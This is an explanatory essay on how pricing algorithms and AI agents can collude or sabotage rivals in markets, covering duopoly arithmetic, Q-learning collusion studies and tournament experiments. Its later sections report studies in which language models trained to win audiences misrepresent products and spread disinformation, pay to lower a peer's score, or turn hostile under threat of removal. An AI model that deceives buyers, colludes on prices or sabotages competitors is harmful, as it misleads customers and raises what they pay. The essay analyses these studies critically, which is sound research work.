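# Collusion and Sabotage Between AI Agents in Markets

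## Competition, collusion and sabotage: the basic ideas

Companies increasingly let software set their prices, place their bids and order their stock. An agent is a program that chooses such market actions for an owner without needing approval for each one. When competing firms all use agents, the prices buyers pay depend on how the agents react to one another. Economists worry in particular about collusion, in which sellers together keep prices high at buyers' expense, and sabotage, in which one seller spends money to harm another's business. Both are far older than computers, but the concept of algorithmic collusion emerged only around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026).

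The programs choose in very different ways. A fixed repricing rule is a formula, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by one cent but never going below cost. A learning algorithm tries out prices and shifts towards those that have brought in more profit. One much-studied kind, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. A language-model agent runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It reads instructions in ordinary English, reasons in text and uses tools such as email, so it can write to a supplier or a competitor as well as change a price.

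On shared platforms such as Amazon Marketplace, many sellers offer the same product on one page with their prices on display, so these programs can read rivals' prices and respond to them. Travel websites and large retailers took up automated pricing first, but Chen, Mislove and Wilson note in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* that small sellers now have the tools too. Amazon also influences who makes the sale by putting one seller in the "buy box", the default "Add to Cart" button. Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers find that Amazon might not always be pitching you the best prices* reported that Wilson's team found sellers with algorithmic pricing were much more likely to get that spot, even though their prices may be higher.

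### Two repricing rules and a book about flies

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out why, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

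The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by almost 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million in 52 days. The price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed the problem, and bordeebook followed at $134.97.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, and needed the markup to cover buying the book from someone else. *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) describes the pair as naive algorithms, each built as if the other's price would stay fixed.

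Nobody colluded or attacked anyone here. Neither rule, as Eisen reconstructed it, accounted for profit, and a new copy at $23 million was unlikely to sell. An absurdly high price alone is therefore poor evidence of collusion. But once Eisen and his friends could predict both sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, they began to think about how to exploit them.

### A duopoly in numbers

A duopoly, a market with two sellers, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose firms A and B make an identical product, and each decides how many units to produce. Each unit costs 30 to make, and the price is 120 minus the total quantity. If A produces *a* units and B produces *b*, A's profit per unit is 90 − *a* − *b*. A's total profit is highest when *a* is half of 90 − *b*, and B's is highest when *b* is half of 90 − *a*.

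If each firm produces 30 units, the price is 60, each earns a profit of 900, and neither can gain by changing its own quantity alone. Only this pair of quantities solves both firms' problems. Economists call it a one-shot Nash equilibrium, and it is the competitive benchmark for the market. Any price above 60 is supracompetitive.

The firms could earn more by cooperating. Their joint profit is highest when they produce 45 units in total, or 22.5 each, which raises the price to 75 and each firm's profit to 1,012.5. But if B keeps producing 22.5, A's best reply is half of 67.5, or 33.75 units. The price then falls to 63.75, and A gains less than B loses because buyers pay a lower price.

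| | A's quantity | B's quantity | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 900 |
| Cartel | 22.5 | 22.5 | 75 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| A cheats on the cartel | 33.75 | 22.5 | 63.75 | 1,139 | 759 |

B can do the same arithmetic, so in a market that opens once and then closes the cartel falls apart.

The benchmark price is competitive even though it is twice the unit cost. Firms can have some power over price without coordinating, as Harrington (2019) explains in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Real repricing agents also choose prices, not quantities. When the goods are identical and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, price competition pushes the benchmark down to cost, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*. Firms are tempted to cheat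 whether they choose quantities or prices.

### How repetition can sustain the cartel

Competing firms usually meet repeatedly. Suppose that A and B choose quantities every day and then see each other's choice. Suppose also that each produces 22.5 as long as both have always done so, and after any departure produces the benchmark quantity of 30 forever. This strategy of permanent reversion goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971).

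A cheat now gains about 126.6 today (1,139 minus 1,012.5) and gives up 112.5 on every later day (1,012.5 minus 900). How these compare depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a firm puts on a dollar of profit in the next round relative to a dollar now. A loss of 112.5 in every round from tomorrow on is worth 112.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating stops paying once that is at least 126.6, which means

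δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9* derives the same threshold for a scaled-down version of this market.

This condition is easy to meet. If interest is the only reason to discount the future, δ equals 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per round, and the cartel survives at any rate up to 89% per round. For a program that reprices daily, a round is one day, so impatience is unlikely to be what keeps such sellers competitive.

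The number of sellers matters more. In a larger cartel, each firm gets a smaller share of the joint profit and gains more by taking the others' customers. Adding a third identical firm raises the threshold in this example from 0.53 to 0.57, and with ten firms it is 0.75. In Ivaldi and colleagues' case of pure price competition, a third firm raises it from 0.50 to 0.67. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), laboratory experiments with people also suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers.

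Harsher punishment makes a cartel easier to sustain. In one scheme from the MIT problem set, both firms respond to a deviation by producing 33.75 units each for one round before they settle at the benchmark. In the duopoly above, that round lowers the price to 52.5 and leaves each firm with a profit of 759, less than it would earn by competing. The threshold falls to about 0.39. The punisher earns as little as the cheat in that round, but it has a reason to go through with the punishment because the strategy repeats the round if either firm shirks. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* describes variants in which the firms fight a price war for a while and then return to the cartel.

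None of this explains how two firms come to follow such strategies. Competing forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many outcomes in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does little to predict whether a given industry will coordinate, or on what price. Each firm must somehow come to expect the other to reward restraint and punish cheating.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

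In explicit collusion, firms communicate to agree on high prices or a division of the market. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an agreement because of how each expects the others to react. Harrington imagines two booksellers whose managers each install a learning algorithm without knowing that the other has done so or understanding how the program works. Profits dip slightly at first, but prices then rise and settle above their old level, and both managers are delighted. Harrington left open how easily this could happen in a market of realistic complexity.

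He also insists that firms collude only when their strategies reward a rival for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. High prices alone don't meet this definition. A government price floor, for example, raises prices, but the firms under it need not be colluding. The fly book wasn't a case of collusion either, because when profnath undercut bordeebook, bordeebook's program raised its own price, which did not punish profnath.

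Some of the literature uses "algorithmic collusion" more loosely, for independent algorithms that end up at supracompetitive prices, however they get there. Hartline (2026) objects to this usage in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, which responds to a 2025 paper by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. In that paper, one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything, while the other learns the best response. Both earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue, whereas one-shot competition would leave them almost none. Hartline agrees that the outcome is non-competitive but argues that it is not collusion, because collusion requires at least two participants and the second seller does only what any competent pricing program should do when demand is stable.

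The narrower usage of "collusion" seems better, mainly because it requires evidence of how a high price came about. Buyers lose from a high price whatever its cause, but *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a survey, notes that algorithms can reach one by learning tit-for-tat or through statistical mistakes. Only tit-for-tat involves the reward and punishment that the narrower usage requires. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by forcing one program to cut its price and watching whether the other retaliates.

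### Sabotage and hard competition

Sabotage is a costly action meant to worsen a rival's result rather than improve one's own product. A saboteur can target the rival's costs, the data it learns from, or its reputation with buyers. Buying up a scarce input makes the rival pay more for what remains. Fake orders will cause a program that estimates demand from incoming orders to misprice; supplying false or degraded data in this way is called data poisoning. False reviews or a bogus complaint to the platform can ruin the rival's reputation.

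Suppose A finds a way to raise B's unit cost from 30 to 45. In the new equilibrium, A makes 35 units and B makes 20, at a price of 65. B's profit falls from 900 to 400 and A's rises to 1,225, so A would pay up to 325 a round for this even if it placed no value on harming B for its own sake. Suppose instead that A improves its factory and cuts its own unit cost from 30 to 15. A then makes 40 units and B makes 25, the price drops to 55, and profits are 1,600 for A and 625 for B.

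B is worse off in both cases, so harm to a rival cannot distinguish sabotage from competition. Cheating on a cartel also harms a rival, taking a quarter of the partner's profit, yet competition authorities want it to happen. The effect on buyers is not a reliable test either. They pay more after the sabotage and less after the factory improvement, but they also pay less at first under predatory pricing. There, a firm accepts losses now to drive out or discipline a rival, in the hope of higher profit later.

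A more workable test is whether the action would still be profitable if the rival did not change its behaviour in response. A's factory improvement would be, and so would cheating on the cartel. Raising B's costs would gain A nothing if B kept producing 30 units, and a predatory price would bring only losses.

Cartel punishments also fail this test. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a European case, *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one company's vessels. They list this as a form of retaliation that can support collusion. The targeted company could fairly call it sabotage, and a customer with cargo to send might have called it competition.

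People also dispute the line because it depends on purpose, which is hard to establish when a program chose the action. The owner of a learning algorithm may have asked only for profit, and the program may then have settled on a pricing pattern that happens to ruin a competitor. Hartline thinks regulators may similarly struggle to distinguish a seller that prices naively from one that manipulates the market. He proposes regulating against both, though he admits this may be difficult in practice.

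An investigator can at least ask for the objective that an owner gave the agent. In the figures for A and B, each firm pursues only its own profit. An owner might instead reward an agent for its lead over the rival, by subtracting some multiple λ of the rival's profit from the firm's own. If λ is above zero, an action that lowers B's profit can raise A's score without raising A's profit.

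## How rewards based on comparison change behaviour

Suppose the owners of A and B both score their agents on own profit minus λ times the rival's profit. The weight λ measures how much profit an agent would give up to reduce its rival's profit by a dollar. At λ = 1/2, it would give up to 50 cents. At λ = −1, it values the rival's profit as much as its own. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a similar scale with the sign reversed, so that positive numbers mean altruism.

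### The duopoly with λ added

If A produces *a* units and B produces *b*, A's score is

*a*(90 − *a* − *b*) − λ*b*(90 − *a* − *b*).

Each extra unit from A lowers the price by 1 on everything B sells. A profit-maximiser ignores B's loss, but here it adds λ*b* to A's score. A's best quantity is therefore half of 90 − (1 − λ)*b*, and B's is half of 90 − (1 − λ)*a*. Both conditions hold when each firm produces

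90/(3 − λ).

| λ | Each firm's quantity | Price | Each firm's profit | Value to A of raising B's unit cost by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22.5 | 75 | 1,012.5 | −20 |
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 20 |
| 1/3 | 33.75 | 52.5 | 759 | 33 |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

At λ = −1, the firms reach the cartel outcome in a single round, without threats or punishment, because any profit a firm takes from its partner by cheating is subtracted from its own score. At λ = 1, they produce so much that the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit.

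At λ = 1, A's best choice is 45 units whatever B produces. The firms sell at the same price and have the same unit cost, so the one that sells more earns more as long as the price is above cost. *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly* (2025) describes a company that offers a fixed bonus to whichever of its two plant managers earns the higher profit. Each manager can secure at least half the bonus by producing the equivalent of A's 45 units. When both do so, the company makes zero profit, an outcome known as Schaffer's paradox.

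At λ = 1, A and B gain nothing from forming a cartel, because their scores always add up to zero. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that cooperation offers no benefit in two-player zero-sum games. A and B could each earn 1,012.5 by colluding, but both would still score zero.

For values of λ between 0 and 1, a repeated cartel is possible but requires more patience. Suppose again that any cheating sends both firms back to their one-shot quantities forever. Neither will cheat if

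δ ≥ (3 − λ)²/(17 − 14λ + λ²).

This gives a threshold of 9/17 (0.53) at λ = 0, as before, rising to 0.57 at λ = 1/3 and 0.85 at λ = 0.9. It reaches 1 only at λ = 1. A program that reprices daily would easily exceed 0.85. Comparison therefore lowers prices between competing firms, but unless λ is very close to 1, it does little to stop firms that have learned to reward restraint and punish cheating.

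### What a rival's losses are worth

Now let A raise B's unit cost from 30 to 31, and suppose that both firms still choose their quantities for profit. This could happen if a company's pricing software seeks profit while a separate agent, rewarded by comparison, deals with suppliers. A will produce a third of a unit more and B two thirds of a unit less. A's profit rises by about 20 and B's falls by about 40, so the change in A's score is about

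20 + 40λ.

Even a firm that cared only about its own profit would pay up to 20 to raise B's cost by 1 per unit. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs", after Salop and Scheffman (1983), and *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) treats it as the counterpart of sabotage in the study of industries. At λ = 1 the same act is worth 60, while at λ = −1 an agent would pay to prevent it. If the firms also choose their quantities to maximise their profit lead, the value at λ = 1 falls to 45, because B makes about 45 units and pays 1 more for each.

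Sabotage raises an agent's own profit only if the rival cuts production, but an agent with a positive λ can raise its score even if the rival doesn't. If B kept producing 30 units at the higher cost, its profit would fall by 30 and A's score would rise by 30λ.

With three firms, two can again gain by allying against the third, even when rewards depend only on comparison. Suppose firm C joins A and B in the market, and each agent's score is its own profit minus the average profit of the other two. The scores still add up to zero, as in the three-firm market of *Nash equilibrium of partially asymmetric three-players zero-sum game with two strategic variables* (2018). If someone raises C's unit cost by 1 while all three firms choose quantities to maximise their own profit, the scores of A and B each rise by about 22.5 and C's falls by about 45. A and B therefore have a reason to share the expense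 of attacking C, although each would prefer the other to pay.

### Why a profit-seeking owner might reward a lead

An owner who wants profit can gain by rewarding an agent for something else, because an aggressive reward can work as a commitment. Suppose that B's agent maximises profit and A's owner sets λ = 1. A's agent will produce 45 units whatever B does, and B's best reply is to cut back to 22.5. The price is 52.5, and A earns 1,012.5 instead of 900, while B earns 506. Vickers in 1985 and Fershtman and Judd in 1987 developed this argument, now called strategic delegation, for owners who hire managers.

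B's owner can do the same. If both owners choose λ at the same time and settle on the same value, it will be 1/3, because at that point neither can earn more by changing its own λ. Each firm then makes 759, instead of the 900 it would make if both owners rewarded only profit. Buyers gain because they pay 52.5 instead of 60. Unequal outcomes are also stable in this example. If A's owner has chosen λ = 1 and A will certainly produce 45 units, B's owner earns the most by choosing λ = 0.

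The commitment only works if B's side knows about A's reward or can infer it from A's behaviour. If B never learns of A's λ, A merely overproduces.

More importantly, the argument reverses when firms set prices for similar but not identical products. A firm then benefits when its rival expects it to keep its price high, because the rival will raise its own. Both owners would want a negative λ, which brings the outcome closer to that of a cartel. Most repricing agents set prices, so strategic delegation is a poor reason to expect their owners to reward a lead over rivals.

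Comparison can also shape firms' behaviour without anyone choosing it. If both firms produce 30 units, each earns a profit of 900. If B then moves to 45 units, the price drops to 45 and B's profit falls to 675, but A's falls further, to 450. If A's owner copies the more profitable competitor, A will also move to 45 units, and then neither firm earns anything. A firm producing any other quantity can't earn more than a competitor producing 45, so a market in which firms copy the most profitable firm will tend to end up at that quantity. Schaffer made this evolutionary argument, as did Vega-Redondo in a 1997 paper.

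Developers could set off the same process when they choose between versions of a program. If two versions trade in the same simulated market and the developer keeps the one that earned more, a version that produces 45 units will never earn less than its rival. But if each version trades against a copy of itself, the version that produces 22.5 units earns the most and the one that produces 45 earns nothing. A developer who looks only at profit could therefore end up with either a price war or a cartel, depending on how they pair the programs in trials.

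### Rewards by rank

Many contests pay by rank instead of by the size of the lead. In Lazear and Rosen's 1981 tournament model, output depends on effort and luck, and whoever produces the most gets the larger prize. How hard people work depends on the gap between the two prizes and on how much extra effort improves their odds of winning. *Robust Tournaments* (2025), which builds on this model, points out that the incentive comes from near ties, where a little more effort changes someone's rank.

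Lazear added sabotage to the analysis in 1989. A contestant can move up the ranking by producing more or by making someone else produce less, so a larger gap between prizes encourages both. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Microsoft under Steve Ballmer, where managers graded employees against one another. One engineer reported that colleagues would openly sabotage other people's efforts, often by withholding information.

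Saboteurs hide what they do, so much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) divided 336 students into groups of four. In each group, one student was the employer and chose a contract, and the other three were workers who competed under it. The groups played 30 rounds for real money. Each worker chose a level of effort and a level of sabotage, both costly, and every unit of sabotage removed a unit of output from each of the other two workers. Each worker's output then rose or fell at random by up to 60 units.

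The design allows an exact prediction. One more unit of effort or sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. Effort *e* costs *e*²/70 and sabotage *s* costs *s*²/20, so with a prize gap of Δ a self-interested worker should choose

*e* = 7Δ/24 and *s* = Δ/12.

At the largest gap, 192, that means 56 units of effort and 16 of sabotage. Sabotage by the other two workers would then destroy 32 of each worker's 56 units.

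The students responded to the prize gap in the predicted direction, but less strongly than predicted. Compared with equal pay, the largest gap raised effort by about 21 units and sabotage by about 8. Because two others sabotaged each worker, output rose by only about 5. Workers also averaged 5.7 units of sabotage under equal pay in the basic version, although it cost them money and could not win them anything. Some people evidently enjoy being ahead or doing damage, and a contest organiser cannot remove that motive by changing the prizes. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, participants also sabotaged each other when they could see a ranking, even though everyone received a fixed wage.

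Two changes to the setting reduced sabotage. The basic instructions used neutral language and asked workers to choose "numbers A and B". When the instructions described a workplace and called the second number "sabotage", its average fell from 9.5 to 7.1. When all four players could exchange messages, average sabotage fell to 4.4, effort rose, and employers chose equal pay in 60% of rounds instead of 29%. The gains from communication disappeared in the last round, when players had no future rounds to consider.

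The workers could also have used the messages to collude against the employer, for example by taking turns to win while doing very little work. Harbring and Irlenbusch found no sign of this, perhaps because the employer could read every message.

### How many rivals, and which one to attack

Contests with more rivals should have less sabotage, according to an argument that Chowdhury and Gürtler trace to Konrad in 2000. Extra effort improves a contestant's chances against everyone, while sabotaging one rival improves the saboteur's chances only against that rival and also helps all the other contestants, who took no part in it. A and B face this problem when they consider attacking C.

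A 2008 experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch found that group size made no difference to the amount of sabotage. But each act of sabotage damaged every opponent at once, so contestants could not leave the sabotage to others. Having many competitors is a safeguard only when a saboteur has to choose which of them to harm. An agent that corrupts a data source on which all its competitors rely would harm them all at once, as in the experiment.

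When contestants sabotage each other, the strongest is usually the best target. If there is one prize and A expects C to beat everyone else, A gains only by harming C. In a three-person laboratory contest that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, players who led before the final round suffered the most sabotage. Players who expected this worked less in the early rounds. Theory also suggests that the most able contestants may not enter at all. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider keeping talents and interim results secret the most important remedy, but this is difficult on a marketplace where prices and seller ratings are public.

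The best target for sabotage depends on how prizes are distributed. If everyone except the last-placed contestant wins, it makes more sense to attack the weakest. Teams can also be vulnerable through their weakest member.

Most of the field evidence comes from sport, where researchers can use fouls as a measure of sabotage. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that after Spanish football increased the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls. In judo world championships, lower-ranked fighters made more use of defensive moves that referees may penalise. Fighters also used these moves more against higher-ranked opponents, and more after a rule change let each fighter commit one without a penalty. These studies support the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, although fouls are a crude measure of sabotage and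 defending is also a legitimate part of football.

### AI agents that learn by winning

Developers often reward AI systems for how well they do relative to others. In the fighting games of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the winner of a match receives +1 and the loser −1. The baseline algorithms learned poorly from a reward that came only at the end, so the designers added one that weighs damage dealt against damage received. A user can make the program more aggressive by adjusting the weights, much as an owner could by raising λ.

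Developers also compete by rank. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models two AI laboratories racing on a benchmark as a Lazear–Rosen tournament, on the grounds that the top model attracts a disproportionate share of attention, traffic and contracts. In the pricing test in *EconEvals* (2025), by contrast, each language-model agent only has to maximise its own profit. An incentive to outperform others can also come from a game's rules, as in a data-poisoning contest described later, or from an owner's instructions, as with the vending agents described after it.

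*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what models learn when their training rewards them for winning over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. A second also taught it to predict the audience's reasons.

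The trained models usually beat their original versions and were usually less honest. For the sales results below, another model judged which pitches misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Gain in win rate over the original (percentage points) | Pitches with misrepresentation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred version only | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with audience's reasons | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
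| Llama, preferred version only | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with audience's reasons | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |

One pitch, from a model trained with the audience's reasons, described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In the election task, disinformation rose under both methods for both models, from 5.70% of statements to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, however, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the trained version won more often.

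The results in *Moloch's Bargain* show a less consistent link between sales and deception than its abstract suggests. The abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the larger sales gain had a rise in deceptive marketing of less than 6%. Under one training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its win rate barely changed, so deception did not reliably win customers. The absolute increase in deception in the sales task was also small, at most about five extra misleading pitches per thousand.

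El and Zou checked the Llama sales gain with people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that training on an audience's choices can make a model both more persuasive and less truthful. It gives much less evidence about sabotage, because the models had no means of damaging a competitor and the victims of a false pitch are its readers. The main experiments also didn't include a model that learned from absolute scores, such as a separate rating for each pitch. Such a model might have learned to exaggerate just as much.

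### Would language models pay to hurt a competitor?

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, came closer to measuring λ directly. They had eight language models choose among options that gave points to the model and to a peer. In one set, the options were 5 points for the model and 7 for the peer; 4 and 1; 2 and −2; or −1 and −6. A model that maximises only its own points should choose the first. The second is best for a λ between 1/6 and 2/3, the third for a λ between 2/3 and 3/4, and the fourth for any higher λ.

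Each model chose three times, first without feedback, then after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and finally after seeing an assumed choice by the peer. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that imposed large penalties on the peer, even when this lowered its own score. In another set, after the peer had made an aggressive choice, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower the peer's score. Mistral Small cooperated throughout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing the second option and defended it on ethical grounds, although it also put them ahead.

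These choices show that some models will give up points to hurt a peer without being trained to. But Ramamoorthy and colleagues varied what the models knew about their standing, not the reward. They also say that a model's own points and its lead rise together in the set of options above, when the lead actually grows as the model's own points fall. This error makes their comparisons between sets hard to interpret.

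*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) varied the incentive in group discussions between four leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. In the competitive version, the instructions called the discussion a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would "be removed from the platform". Another model then scored the contributions for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery.

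On open-ended research questions, the average score for hostile behaviour rose from 0.25 in ordinary debates to 1.15 in competitive ones, and factual accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.10. On questions with a definite answer, the behaviour score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Feedback from a fair judge after each round lowered the behaviour score on research questions to 0.55. This fits evidence from people that the setting of a contest can matter as well as its prizes.

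But the competitive instructions combined a relative reward, a threat to remove the loser and a statement that the game was zero-sum, and any of these could have provoked the hostility. The models could also attack one another only in words, and they lost nothing by doing so. Boasting in a debate is quite different from paying to disrupt a competitor's supplies.

There appears to be no clean test of absolute against relative reward for AI agents in a market. Such a test would keep the models, market and available tools the same, and change only whether an agent's score depends on its own profit or on its lead over its rival. It would also let each agent pay to harm the other. The test could check a prediction from the duopoly. If agents still choose quantities to maximise profit, the most an agent will pay to raise its rival's unit cost by 1 should increase from about 20 to about 60 as λ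 rises from 0 to 1.

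## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

In a market that opens once, an agent that seeks only its own profit should charge the benchmark price. Economists who simulate pricing algorithms usually give each seller this objective (λ = 0) but let the market open hundreds of thousands of times. The programs often end up charging far more than the benchmark, and researchers disagree about whether this is collusion or bad learning. Much of the work uses Q-learning, which is slow by modern standards but lets a researcher look up what a trained program would do in every situation.

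### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates, with a row for each state (what the program can see before it acts) and a column for each action. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers that each choose one of 15 prices every round. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so each seller's table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price *a* in state *s* and then pricing as well as possible in all later rounds.

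After each round the program updates one cell, for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, and *s′* is the state it has moved to. The highest number in the row for the new state, max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), is the program's current estimate of what the future is worth. The discount factor δ has the same meaning as in the cartel calculation and is 0.95 in the main simulations. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest round gets relative to all earlier rounds.

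Suppose α is 0.15 and both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. If they keep doing so, each earns 0.322 a round, which is worth 0.322/(1 − 0.95) = 6.44. Suppose also that the program's table holds 6.44 for staying at 1.78 and 6.46 for cutting to 1.62. It therefore cuts, takes customers from its rival and earns 0.354. But in earlier rounds the rival has answered such cuts with low prices, so the best number in the row for the new state is only 6.17. The estimate for the cut becomes

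0.85 × 6.46 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.17) = 6.42.

One of the program's 3,375 numbers has fallen by 0.04, so it will keep its price at 1.78 the next time both prices are at that level, although its code contains no reference to a cartel or a punishment.

If the program always chose the price with the highest number in its table, it would never learn that another price's number was too low. To explore, it picks a price at random with probability *e*^(−βt) in round *t*. In the main simulations β is 0.000004, so 67% of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, but only 2% after a million. The program visits each cell about 20 times on average through random choices alone.

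### High prices and a forced price cut

Each unit costs 1 to produce in the main version of this market, and seller 1's sales are

*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/μ) / [*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/μ) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/μ) + 1].

Economists call this logit demand. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither seller. The parameter μ, here 1/4, measures how different the two products are. The closer it is to zero, the more customers switch sellers over a small price gap. The benchmark price is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. The 15 available prices run in equal steps from 1.43 to 1.97, so the programs can price below the benchmark or above the cartel price.

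Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They treated learning as complete once both programs' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Nearly every session met this condition, taking from about 400,000 to several million rounds.

They measured the outcome with a profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − benchmark profit)/(cartel profit − benchmark profit),

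which is 0 at the benchmark and 1 at the cartel. In this market the benchmark profit is 0.223 per firm and the cartel profit 0.337, so two sellers at 1.78 have a profit gain of about 0.87. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the main setting it was 0.85. The two programs settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the others they charged different prices, moved through a repeating cycle, or both.

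To find out what held these prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically costing the program that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit.

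When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival responded to a forced cut with a price of about 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. After a small cut, prices therefore fell further before they recovered, which would not happen if the programs simply drifted back to their earlier price. The program that made the cut also lowered its own price again as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high, because its table already reflected the price war that would follow.

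None of the trained programs used the permanent reversion that sustained the cartel between firms A and B. Programs that explore will eventually cut their prices by accident, and a pair that punished every cut permanently would get stuck at low prices. The punishment was also milder than it could have been, since 1.54 is still above the benchmark.

The profits largely disappeared when punishment was impossible or pointless. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, and their profit gain was only slightly above what rounding to the nearest available price could produce. When δ fell to 0.35, the gain dropped to 0.16, and rounding could explain up to 0.12 of that. The same learning method therefore found roughly competitive prices when those were the only equilibrium.

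### Taking turns

Two sellers rarely change their prices at the same instant. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) simulates two Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices, so each price stays fixed while the rival responds. Each program needs only its rival's current price as input. It can respond to a price cut without a record of earlier rounds, which keeps the table of values it learns much smaller.

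The programs often settled on a constant high price when they had few prices to choose from, and Klein found that they supported it with rewards and punishments. As the number of prices grew, they more often fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. Petrol prices in many cities follow a similar pattern. The programs' average prices in these cycles were above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one program could have earned more by pricing differently.

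Ballestero's *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* added uncertainty to this market. Profits stayed above the competitive level, but as uncertainty grew, price wars replaced both constant prices and regular cycles, since a price cut is harder to interpret when it might have an innocent cause.

### High prices without punishment

Programs can also end up at high prices because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Suppose both sellers in the logit market happen to test a price of 1.47 in some rounds and 1.92 in others, always at the same time. Each sells 23% less at the higher price, but a seller that made the same increase alone would sell 73% less. A program that ignores its rival's price will estimate from these rounds that the increase reduces its sales by only 23%, and it will choose 1.92.

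Klein reviews work that found this mistake in two settings. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that pricing systems which estimate demand as if they were monopolists can underestimate how strongly customers react to price. Hansen, Misra and Pai studied a simple learning rule that favours whichever price might still turn out to be best. When sales data contained little noise, competing programs began testing the same prices at the same time and failed to learn that undercutting each other was profitable. This route to high prices may be fragile, because a similar result for programs that choose quantities broke down after minor changes to how profits depended on those quantities.

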